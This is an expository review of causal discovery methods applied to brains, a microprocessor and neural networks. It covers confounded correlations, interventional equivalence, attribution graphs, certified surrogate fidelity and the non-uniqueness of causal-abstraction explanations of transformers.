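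### False connections with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete (2020) studied a case in which every neuron can be recorded for as long as necessary. They arranged simulated neurons in a ring, according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020). Each neuron had the same pattern of connections to the others, and a single parameter set the strength of all the connections. When the connections were strong, as in circuits thought to hold memories, patterns of activity emerged across the ring, and a wide range of methods inferred connections between highly correlated but unconnected neurons.

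A good method should explain away such correlations by accounting for the neurons' shared inputs. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the process that generated the data and the statistical model fitted to them.

The same failure can occur without any recurrence. Suppose C is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and

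A = s × max(C, 0) + noise
B = s × max(C, 0) + noise

The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The function max(C, 0) is a standard nonlinearity in artificial networks. An analyst assumes that everything is linear and regresses B on A and C. The weight on A should be zero, because setting A does not change B.

| s | Correlation between A and B | Weight on A with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
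| 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A straight line in C cannot reproduce the bend at zero. A has the same bend, so the regression puts weight on A to compensate. The error grows with the correlation. Replacing C with max(C, 0) in the regression reduces the weight on A to zero.

This result applies to transformers better than the brain-scan results do, because it requires only correlated variables and a wrong equation. Linear surrogates of nonlinear networks, such as the Causal Concept Graphs fitted to GPT-2, meet both conditions. Recording only some of the variables adds hidden common causes, which worsens the problem.

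The errors shrink when correlations are weak or the model is right. *Network discovery with DCM* tested the method with the right model. DCM, or dynamic causal modelling, describes how brain regions drive one another and how this activity produces the scan. On 200 datasets simulated from a DCM, it found the correct set of connections every time. The connections ran in both directions, so the test did not cover the direction of one-way influences. An analyst of a neural network could also get the model right by using the network's own equations, but would then have no need to infer the connections.

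Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) describes another remedy proposed by Das and Fiete, a simple suppressive input that pushes the whole network far from its usual state. Measurements taken shortly afterwards could reduce the bias, probably because the neurons have less time to build up correlations through their loops. They argue that simple correlations from enough such data could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings. The suppressive input is itself an intervention, though a much cruder one than setting individual neurons.

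A single pass through a feedforward network has no usual state to disturb, so the nearest equivalent is to choose inputs on which the features of interest are uncorrelated, such as pictures with randomly placed shapes.

### Using the speed of direct connections

In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) show that correlations can reveal connections even when most of the network is unrecorded. They simulated 1,000 neurons, each with input from about 100 others, and recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours. Their method relies on direct connections acting faster than indirect ones.

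A synapse and the neuron that receives its signal smooth out fast fluctuations. For the type of neuron in the simulation, doubling the frequency of a fluctuation cuts the contribution of a direct connection by a factor of about 2.8. A route through a third neuron involves this smoothing twice, so its contribution falls by a factor of about 8. The same is true of the correlation that two neurons owe to a shared input. At high enough frequencies, the direct connections dominate:

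C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

C_ij is the correlation between neurons i and j at a given frequency, and C_ii and C_jj are each neuron's correlation with itself. V_ij is the effect of the direct connection from j to i, and the star marks a complex conjugate, which here reverses the order in time. Because each neuron responds only after a delay, the analyst can separate V_ij from V_ji and so find the direction of the connection. The analyst doesn't need to know the rest of the network, so hidden common causes matter much less than they do for PC.

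Wakhloo and Mizera's derivation assumes steady, irregular activity that is not organised into changing patterns across the whole network. This assumption seems to exclude the strongly connected ring, so their result does not contradict Das and Fiete's. Wakhloo and Mizera speculate that the method would also work with network-wide patterns that change slowly enough.

The method does not transfer to a single pass through a transformer, because no route is faster than another. A feature in layer 1 may affect layer 3 directly through the residual stream and indirectly through layer 2, but both effects arrive together in layer 3's input. A table of activations therefore lacks the timing evidence found in millisecond recordings of a real circuit.

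Two other recent simulations had mixed results. In one, *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) fitted a deliberately mismatched model to 40 neurons and recovered part of the wiring. The simulation recorded all 40 neurons and gave each its own independent outside input. The recording lasted only 98 seconds, so the errors may come from the small sample as well as from the mismatch.

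*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons drives another. A model with no information about the wiring largely missed the connections between the two populations and relied instead on nonexistent connections within the second. The researchers gave another model a list of which neurons in the first population connected to which in the second, and ruled out connections within the second. This second model recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths.

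The unconstrained model's mistake resembles the false arrows between features of the same layer in the Causal Concept Graphs. A transformer's architecture also rules out arrows within a layer, but it does not narrow the connections between layers to a short list.

### A microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They recorded its 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip is deterministic and the experimenter can read and change any part of it, as with a neural network's forward pass, but it also has memory and feedback, which a forward pass lacks.

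The study inferred connections using Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the other signal's own past provides. Each signal was the average switching activity in one of five areas of the chip, similar to what an electrode records from a patch of brain. The areas covered parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions, the registers and accumulator, which hold numbers, and the status bits, which record facts about recent results.

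| Connection | Granger causality | Actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | found | exists |
| Registers to accumulator | found | exists |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | found in Donkey Kong | does not exist |
| Accumulator to registers | missed in Pitfall | exists |

The chip's wiring is the same in every game, so an arrow that appears in some games but not others reflects the program as well as the chip. Graphs fitted to a neural network's activations likewise depend on the choice of prompts. Jonas and Kording conclude that they gained some high-level insights from the method but learned little about how the processor works.

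Other methods found real patterns that were easy to misread. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. An analysis similar to the search for functional networks in GPT-2 reduced all the activity to six components. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed its memory read-write signal. Finding the clock and this signal did not explain how the chip processes information.

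Among 64 transistors, most pairs were weakly correlated, yet treating the transistors as independent predicted their joint activity very poorly. An algorithm such as PC, which starts by testing pairs, could delete many real connections in a system like this. PC fails on the parity example for the same reason, and processors routinely compute parity because it gives the last digit when they add binary numbers.

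Jonas and Kording also intervened by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. These 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that happened to matter for only one game in this test, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiments correctly identified parts that a game needed, but they did not reveal what those parts did. Similarly, finding that the removal of a group of neurons ruins a language model's score on one benchmark does not by itself show what those neurons do.

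The chip's designers gave its parts separate functions, which should make it easier to analyse than a trained network. Jonas and Kording were limited to the games' start-up code, and they point out that lesions would be more informative if they could control exactly which instructions the processor was running. An analyst can come close to this with a neural network by choosing inputs that require only one kind of computation.

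### Transformers compiled from known programs

A closer test is possible with *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The purpose of each part of the transformer is known from the program. A literature search found no study that ran a standard causal discovery algorithm, such as PC or FCI, on the activations of a compiled transformer.

The theory gives reasons to expect poor results. To reverse a list of n tokens, a program can work out n and then, at the third position, copy the token from position n − 2. Suppose an analyst records n, the position n − 2 and the output token for many lists of random letters. PC would link n and n − 2, because each determines the other. But each letter is equally likely at every position, so the output is independent of both. PC would therefore leave the output isolated, although setting the position variable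 changes which token the transformer copies. Recording the list's letters as well would not restore the link between position and output, because PC deletes it before it conditions on anything.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) comes closest to an observational test. Its method learns codes from the activations of attention heads and uses them to decide which parts of a transformer carry out the task and so make up the circuit. It ranked the parts of four compiled transformers without error, including ones that reverse and sort lists. But the test counted a part as in the circuit if it wrote something non-trivial to the residual stream, so detecting activity was almost enough to pass. The method also returns only a list of parts, without the arrows between them.

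Programs that intervene can recover the arrows. ACDC, the program in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), overwrites the activations that connections carry and looks for a smaller set of connections that preserves the behaviour when the rest are overwritten. It perfectly recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers, one with 10 connections and one with 15, when it overwrote the activations with zeros.

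Even when a system's wiring is known, the correct circuit depends on the intervention used to define it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares setting a connection to zero with resampling, which replaces its activation with one from a different input. If a connection carries the value 5 on every input, setting it to zero may ruin the output, but resampling replaces the 5 with another 5 and changes nothing. The two interventions can therefore define different circuits for the same transformer. Three search programs failed to recover the whole circuit under one definition, but all three recovered it perfectly when the definition used the same intervention as the search.

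## What interventions on the network add

Setting a variable in an experiment can split a Markov equivalence class into smaller ones. Statisticians have worked out which experiments do this and how many an analyst needs in the worst case. Overwriting activations is one such experiment, and in compiled transformers it recovered wiring that the PC algorithm would probably have got wrong.

### Equivalence after an experiment

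Setting a variable cuts every arrow that points into it. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, use this fact to extend Markov equivalence to a series of experiments. Two DAGs are interventionally equivalent if they allow exactly the same distributions of results across the whole series. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that this holds when two conditions are met:

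- The DAGs have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.
- For each experiment, they still have the same adjacencies as each other after one deletes the arrows into the variables that the experiment sets.

The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C meet the first condition. Setting A leaves the chain intact but removes the arrow from B to A in the other two graphs, so it identifies the chain but can't separate the reversed chain from the fork. Setting C likewise identifies only the reversed chain. Setting B distinguishes all three, because it leaves only B → C in the chain, only B → A in the reversed chain and both arrows in the fork. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, therefore recommends randomising the middle variable. With the Gaussian weights used earlier, do(B = 1) raises only C in the chain, by 0.5, and only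 A in the reversed chain, by 0.8. In the fork it raises both.

For each variable, the theorem requires at least one experiment that does not intervene on it. Suppose an analyst only sets X1 and watches X2. The analyst cannot distinguish the graph X2 → X1 from the graph with no arrow, because setting X1 cuts any arrow into it. A single experiment without interventions meets the requirement for every variable.

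Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which is false for a network's activations. They conjecture that the result holds more widely. Determinism can make interventions more useful, as in the earlier copy example, where only setting H could distinguish the two graphs.

Inferring a missing arrow from a missing effect still requires faithfulness. The inference would give the wrong answer in the cancellation example, where setting A alone does not change the average of C. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes faithfulness in both the experimental and the observational data.

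### How many experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments are needed to identify any DAG over N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient for N > 2 and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the number falls to ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1.

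| Variables | One randomised at a time | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Binary numbers show where the logarithm comes from. Eight variables can be labelled 000 to 111, with one experiment for each of the three digits. Each experiment randomises every variable that has a 1 in that position. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, some experiment randomises exactly one of the variables and shows whether it directly affects the other. If it doesn't, the arrow may run the other way or may not exist. Deciding between these takes a second test that either randomises only the other variable or leaves both alone. No pair that includes 111 gets this second test, because all three experiments randomise 111. A fourth run with no intervention provides it. With seven variables, the label 111 is unnecessary and three experiments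 are enough.

Forcing dozens of features at once may push a network far from its normal operation. If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, with k less than N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give the worst-case number as

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log2 k

For 64 variables and k = 8, this is 7 + 12 = 19 experiments.

These figures assume no hidden common causes, no selection of cases and no feedback loops. They also assume that every test of independence gives the right answer, which requires faithfulness and unlimited data.

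An analyst who already knows the CPDAG needs fewer experiments. Let c be the size of the largest group of variables all joined to each other by undirected edges. Eberhardt conjectured that log2 c experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved this in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* and gave a fast algorithm for choosing the experiments. The chain has c = 2, so it needs one experiment. A surrogate with c = 3 needs two, however many variables it has.

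Hidden common causes make the problem harder, because two variables can be statistically dependent in an ordinary run even if neither affects the other. Addanki and colleagues show that finding which variables affect which, directly or indirectly, requires two experiments for every pair, one that sets the first variable but not the second and one that does the reverse. Eight experiments can cover every pair among 64 variables. There are 70 ways to choose four experiments out of eight, so each variable can be set in a different group of four. For any two variables, each is then set in at least one experiment where the other is not.

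Finding the direct arrows and the hidden causes as well can take far more experiments. For some graphs, any plan fixed in advance needs a number of experiments proportional to the number of variables, even if each hidden cause affects only two variables.

These counts rarely limit someone who has a network's weights, because they can set every variable of a small surrogate in an afternoon. Finding variables worth setting is usually harder.

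### Concepts switched off at random

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, combined interventions with a fitted graph. They wanted to explain image classifiers in terms of concepts that a person could recognise, and worked in three steps:

1. They trained autoencoders at several depths of the classifier. Each one rewrites the activations as a set of maps that show where in the picture a feature appears. Training favoured sparse, smooth maps that preserved the classifier's output.
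2. They ran many pictures through the classifier with the autoencoders in place. On each run they set every map to zero independently with probability 0.1, and recorded the values of the maps.
3. They averaged each map to a single number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network in which the variables at each level depend on those at the level before.

The arrows come from the layer order, with one from every concept at one level to every concept at the next, and the data determine only the arrows' probabilities. In a network trained to detect pedestrians, the strongest concept had an expected causal effect of 0.175 on the output. A concept that seemed to pick out a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one for feet had an effect of less than 0.001.

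These effects compare setting a concept with leaving it alone, so they are smaller than the difference between on and off. Suppose a concept is on in half of all pictures, and the output has a probability of 0.9 when the concept is on and 0.1 when it is off. Setting the concept to "on" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4, while the difference between on and off is 0.8.

Averaging a map discards the location and shape of the response. A strong response to a head in one of a hundred positions has the same average as a response a hundredth as strong in every position.

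Using two bins also weakens the experiment. If a concept is naturally in the high bin for half of the pictures, zeroing one map in ten moves 5% of all records into the low bin, which already holds 50%. Only one low record in eleven comes from the intervention. The fitted probabilities therefore reflect mostly natural differences between pictures, and any detail lost in the averaging can act as a latent confounder. Suppose the concept has no effect, but a lost detail makes the output's probability 0.9 in naturally high pictures and 0.1 in naturally low ones. The fitted probability is then 0.9 for the high bin and 0.17 for the low bin, which looks like a large effect. Comparing the runs where the program zeroed the map with the other runs would correctly show no effect. Harradon and colleagues read their effects off the fitted graph and do not report this comparison.

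Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, measure effects in the network itself. They start at the output for one class and work backwards. For each neuron in a layer, they cut its connections to the neurons already selected in the next layer. If this significantly lowers the class score, the neuron stays in the graph and becomes a target for the layer below. When they weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, they selected nearly the same neurons, with 98% to 100% of them appearing in every run. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but weaker evidence for individual arrows, because they cut all of a neuron's connections to the selected targets together and measure only the final output.

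### Attribution graphs

Anthropic calculates the arrows in its attribution graphs instead of finding them through repeated experiments. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the transformer's MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons it has in addition to attention layers. The transcoder imitates the MLPs' outputs using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

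The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they make two adjustments. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real block, to supply the missing amount. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another, at their values in the original run, along with the scaling factors used in normalisation. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

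edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (fixed weight from s to t)

If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.4, the edge has a value of 1.2. A program then prunes the weaker nodes and edges until the graph is small enough for a person to read.

These arrows don't require the faithfulness assumption, because no one infers them from correlations. They do assume that the transcoder's features work in the same way as the neurons they replace. The exact match on the original prompt is not evidence for this, because the error nodes guarantee that match. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph does not explain whatever passes through them. The graph also omits any effect a feature has by changing which words the model attends to, because attention is frozen.

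Interventions on the original model can test the result. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered Sacramento. This strongly supports an intermediate step that represents the state, though the intervention tested a group of features and not each edge between them.

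Coverage was limited. Without the error nodes and the other adjustments, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched the original model's next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Models that agree on everything observed

An experiment is most informative when the remaining explanations predict different results. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Interventional Separation Selection that uses this principle. It starts with every candidate model that fits the recorded data, finds an intervention for which two of them predict different results, runs it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when the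 remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, those predictions are all correct, including the ones for interventions nobody ran.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of any method that only observes. Suppose two candidates fit the observational data equally well but disagree on a share d of the interventions. Any prediction about one of those interventions must be wrong for at least one candidate, so the method's error rate must be at least d/2 for at least one of the candidates. More observational data does not lower this bound.

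The experiments use pictures of three handwritten digits, each in a colour between green and red. If the first digit, the pointer, is below 5, it selects the second digit. Otherwise it selects the third. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get every label right by reading only the colours.

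Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those of the shape-based rule on 26% of the edits, because the networks had learned to use the digits' colours. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this figure fell to 3%.

This is a more realistic version of the earlier problem of copies, because shape and colour carry the same information about a digit's size in the recorded pictures.

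The program then audited 18 networks built for the purpose. Each network processed every digit separately and summarised it in one internal unit, and the candidate models differed in how those units responded to shape and colour. For edits up to a moderate cost, certifying a network's behaviour took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random without regard to disagreement. The candidates included the true model for 96% of the pictures. In all 1,728 runs on those pictures, the candidates that had not been ruled out predicted the network's output probability to within 0.05 on every permitted intervention.

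The result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers knew which internal unit corresponded to which digit, and the possible causes of each variable were given in advance. In a language model, an analyst would first have to find the variables.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

Khanzadeh and colleagues built three of the networks to break the guarantee. In every candidate model, the pointer's internal unit determined which digit was selected. In these three networks, a separate part read the pointer and selected the digit, so the unit had no effect on the answer, although it still matched the selection on every recorded picture.

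Certificates that covered only edits to the pictures were sound, because the candidates could describe the networks' behaviour correctly even with the wrong internal route. Certificates failed when they also covered interventions on the pointer's unit. With the larger of two cost limits, 97% of these runs ended with a false certificate. The program looks only for interventions on which the candidates' predictions differ. All the candidates predicted that setting the unit would change the selection, so the program did not test that prediction.

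Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false certificates. Random checks are inefficient for separating candidates, but they can test assumptions that all the candidates share. If a surrogate is wrong on a share ρ of interventions, the number of random checks needed to find an error with probability 1 − β is at most

ln(1/β) / ρ

If a surrogate is wrong 5% of the time, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Rarer errors require proportionally more checks.

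Analysts often compare a few plausible graphical surrogates and keep the one that best predicts the results of some chosen experiments. If every graph contains the same false arrow, those experiments may never test it. Some tests should therefore use interventions for which all the graphs predict the same result.

### How many runs support a claim

Most surrogates are only approximately right, so it is often more useful to estimate how often they fail than to search for a single failure. Asiaee treats this as an ordinary problem of estimating an average. The analyst specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the surrogate and the network give the same answer. The quantity of interest is the average score over both distributions. For n independent tests, with n fixed in advance, the observed average is within

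√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

This guarantee does not hold if the analyst checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, because each check is another opportunity to mistake chance for a finding. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, instead uses confidence sequences, whose intervals hold at every sample size simultaneously. The more efficient version works like a series of fair bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the method rejects any value for which the money grows that much.

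In one test, Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. Asiaee then intervened by copying in some of the kept neurons' activations from a run on another picture, and scored the simplified network by its agreement with the original.

| Chance of copying each neuron | Estimated agreement | Could the method certify at least 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | yes, after 64 tests |
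| 0.5 | 0.689 | no |

The two rows describe the same pair of networks. A claim that a surrogate has "99% fidelity" means little without the distribution of interventions used to measure it. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from mild to severe.

The method also worked on GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must identify who received an object. Copying the activations of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one restored 97% of the normal behaviour on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify at least 90%. But three of those heads alone restored 96% and passed the same threshold after 110 tests. Asiaee states that the method estimates a chosen score and does not establish that the explanation has the right causal structure.

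Analysts who test many arrows must also correct for the number of tests. With 20 arrows and an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest correction limits each arrow's error rate to 0.25%. Analysts who oversample interventions where failures seem likely must give those results less weight in the average, or the surrogate will look worse than it is on the stated distribution.

### Activations that never occur

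All of these experiments may force activations to values, or combinations of values, that no input could produce. Harradon and colleagues raise this objection to editing activations directly, which breaks the correlations between parts of a layer and may give misleading results. They expected an autoencoder to preserve those correlations when someone edits its code. That is plausible for small edits, but there may be no picture that produces a code with a whole map set to zero.

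Intervening on a network can reveal an effect that never occurs on real inputs. Suppose a neuron H varies between 0 and 5 on real inputs, and the output contains the term max(H − 10, 0). Forcing H to 20 raises the output by 10. The network's equations do imply an arrow from H to the output, but it has no effect on any real input. The result is therefore useful for describing what the network could do, but misleading as an explanation of its ordinary behaviour.

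Zeroing can cause the same error less obviously, because removing a neuron sounds neutral. If another neuron's value always lies between 5 and 6, zero is an extreme value for it. Patching copies values from a real run, so each one is realistic on its own, but the combination can still be impossible. If two neurons always carry the same value, copying only one of them from another prompt can make their values differ.

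*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) proposes changing the input instead and letting the network compute the rest. To suppress a neuron, the program moves the input step by step in the direction that reduces the neuron's activation with the smallest change to the input. The network can reach every state along the way. The program then tests which other neurons changed and draws an arrow to each of them.

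One of Bleher's examples is a small hand-built network that sorts points in the plane by quadrant. In the top-right quadrant, neuron N1 equals x, neuron N4 equals y, and neuron N5 in the next layer equals x + y. Setting N5 to zero while leaving N1 and N4 positive gives a state that no input can produce. Bleher's program moves the point diagonally towards the origin, which reduces the activations of all three neurons together.

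The resulting graph has correct arrows from N1 and N4 to N5. It also has arrows from N5 back to N1 and N4, although the network has no connections in that direction. Bleher interprets these backward arrows as showing that N5 can't be switched off without reducing its inputs. This is true, but it is not an effect of N5 on those inputs. Only 40% of the arrows in this network's graphs correspond to direct connections.

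The backward arrows show the drawback of this remedy. Changing the input intervenes on a common cause of the neurons that respond to it. In the earlier example, deleting the token "def" would lower both A and B, so an analyst who treated the deletion as an experiment on A would draw a false arrow from A to B. The result also depends on how the analyst suppresses A, because deleting the token would affect B but changing whatever else activates A would not.

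Changing the input is therefore the better way to test claims about the input, such as whether a classifier responds to colour or shape. Testing an arrow between two internal variables still requires setting one of them while keeping the input the same. The experimenter can at least choose values within the range recorded on real inputs and check whether the effect persists for small changes.

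## Explanations that interventions leave tied

An analyst who can set any activation in a network may still end up with several conflicting explanations that pass every test. The order of the layers usually determines the direction of the arrows, but the explanations differ in which parts of the network they include and what those parts represent.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues develop in the paper of that name, is a way to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The algorithm is a small SCM whose variables are the steps of a calculation, and an alignment pairs each step with part of the network's activations. The algorithm fits if setting a step's value has the same effect on the algorithm's output as setting the paired activations has on the network's output.

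Take the parity function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs x1 and x2 is 1. One algorithm for it has two steps. It works out V = x1 OR x2 and W = x1 AND x2, then outputs 1 if V is 1 and W is 0. A small hand-built network computes the same function:

H1 = x1 + x2
H2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)
output = H1 − 2 × H2

An output above 0.5 counts as 1. The natural alignment pairs V with H1, where any value above zero counts as 1, and W with H2.

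An interchange intervention tests this alignment with two inputs, a base and a source. It copies the paired activation from the source run into the base run and makes the same swap in the algorithm. For example, if the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping W makes V and W both 1 in the algorithm, so the output is 0. In the network, H1 stays at 1 and H2 becomes 1, so the output is −1, which also counts as 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and this alignment scores 16 out of 16 for both V and W.

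The test can also reject an algorithm. Another way to compute XOR is to copy x1 and then compare the copy with x2. Pairing the copy with H1 scores only 9 out of 16. No other pairing with the hidden layer can be perfect, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same H1 and H2. Swapping in values from either input therefore always has the same result, whereas the algorithm requires different results.

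### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

In one search, researchers looked for circuits with zero error, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still gave every right answer after they deleted the rest of the network. They found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

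The hand-built network shows how one neuron can be read in several ways. H1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails here because both hidden neurons would then be AND gates, which give the same outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1). In a network with more neurons, several readings can remain possible.

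Other readings differ only on combinations of neuron values that never occur in ordinary runs. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, the output neuron could be read as "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are the two neurons that feed it. These gates disagree only when A and B are both 0, which happens on none of the four inputs. Forcing both to 0 would separate them. The 45,000 readings had to fit only ordinary runs, so that count overstates how many interventions leave tied.

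The other search began with algorithms and used interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect alignments, some for each. In another XOR network they tried 56 logical formulas, four of which had perfect alignments. These four are less different than they look, because they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether some intermediate values are negated. One pair also has an extra step that combines a finished XOR with OR without changing the result. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because in the simplest formula either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could represent OR.

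As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

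These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the ties to disappear at larger scale should show why. That seems fair, because the counts rose with size in every comparison they could make.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Some ties come from overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Mueller illustrates this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time would not show that either was a cause.

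Suppose neuron B equals A1 + A2, capped at 1, and A1 and A2 are both 1. Setting either one to zero leaves B at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. An analyst who ablates neurons one at a time would therefore leave A1 and A2 out of the graph.

Self-repair by a backup component is a related case, which philosophers call preemption. Ablating components one at a time may reveal the main component but cannot reveal the backup.

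Testing sets of components would solve both problems, but even 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise and recommends switching components on as well as off. On an input where A1 and A2 are both 0, setting A1 to 1 raises B to 1, which reveals the arrow from A1 to B. Varied prompts also help, because a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms might look interchangeable on questions about countries but behave differently on others.

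Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was well documented. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect by itself.

A surrogate with the arrows A → B → C does not establish that A affects C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder anyway.

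A search that keeps only components that affect the output can miss how the model computes earlier steps. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their graph had no arrows leading into that feature. Mueller reran their method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

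### Freedom in choosing the variables

The alignments above pair each step with whole neurons. Most current work instead uses an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap one coordinate between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. The map is usually a rotation, and researchers train it to maximize the interchange score.

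Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, the most important of which is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, however slightly. For every possible output, each layer must also have some state that leads to it, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

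A small change to the XOR network, setting H1 = x1 + 1.001 × x2, shows how this works. The network gives the same answers as before, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce slightly different activations. An unrestricted map can use that difference to recover x1 and x2 as separate coordinates. Swapping the x1 coordinate then gives the activations the network would have had on the edited input, from which it computes the correct XOR. The algorithm that copies x1, which could not fit before, now scores 16 out of 16, even though the network still does nothing with x1 that it does not also do with x2. The map is what separates the two inputs.

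The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments show that even networks that don't solve it can get perfect alignment scores. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With an elaborate nonlinear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

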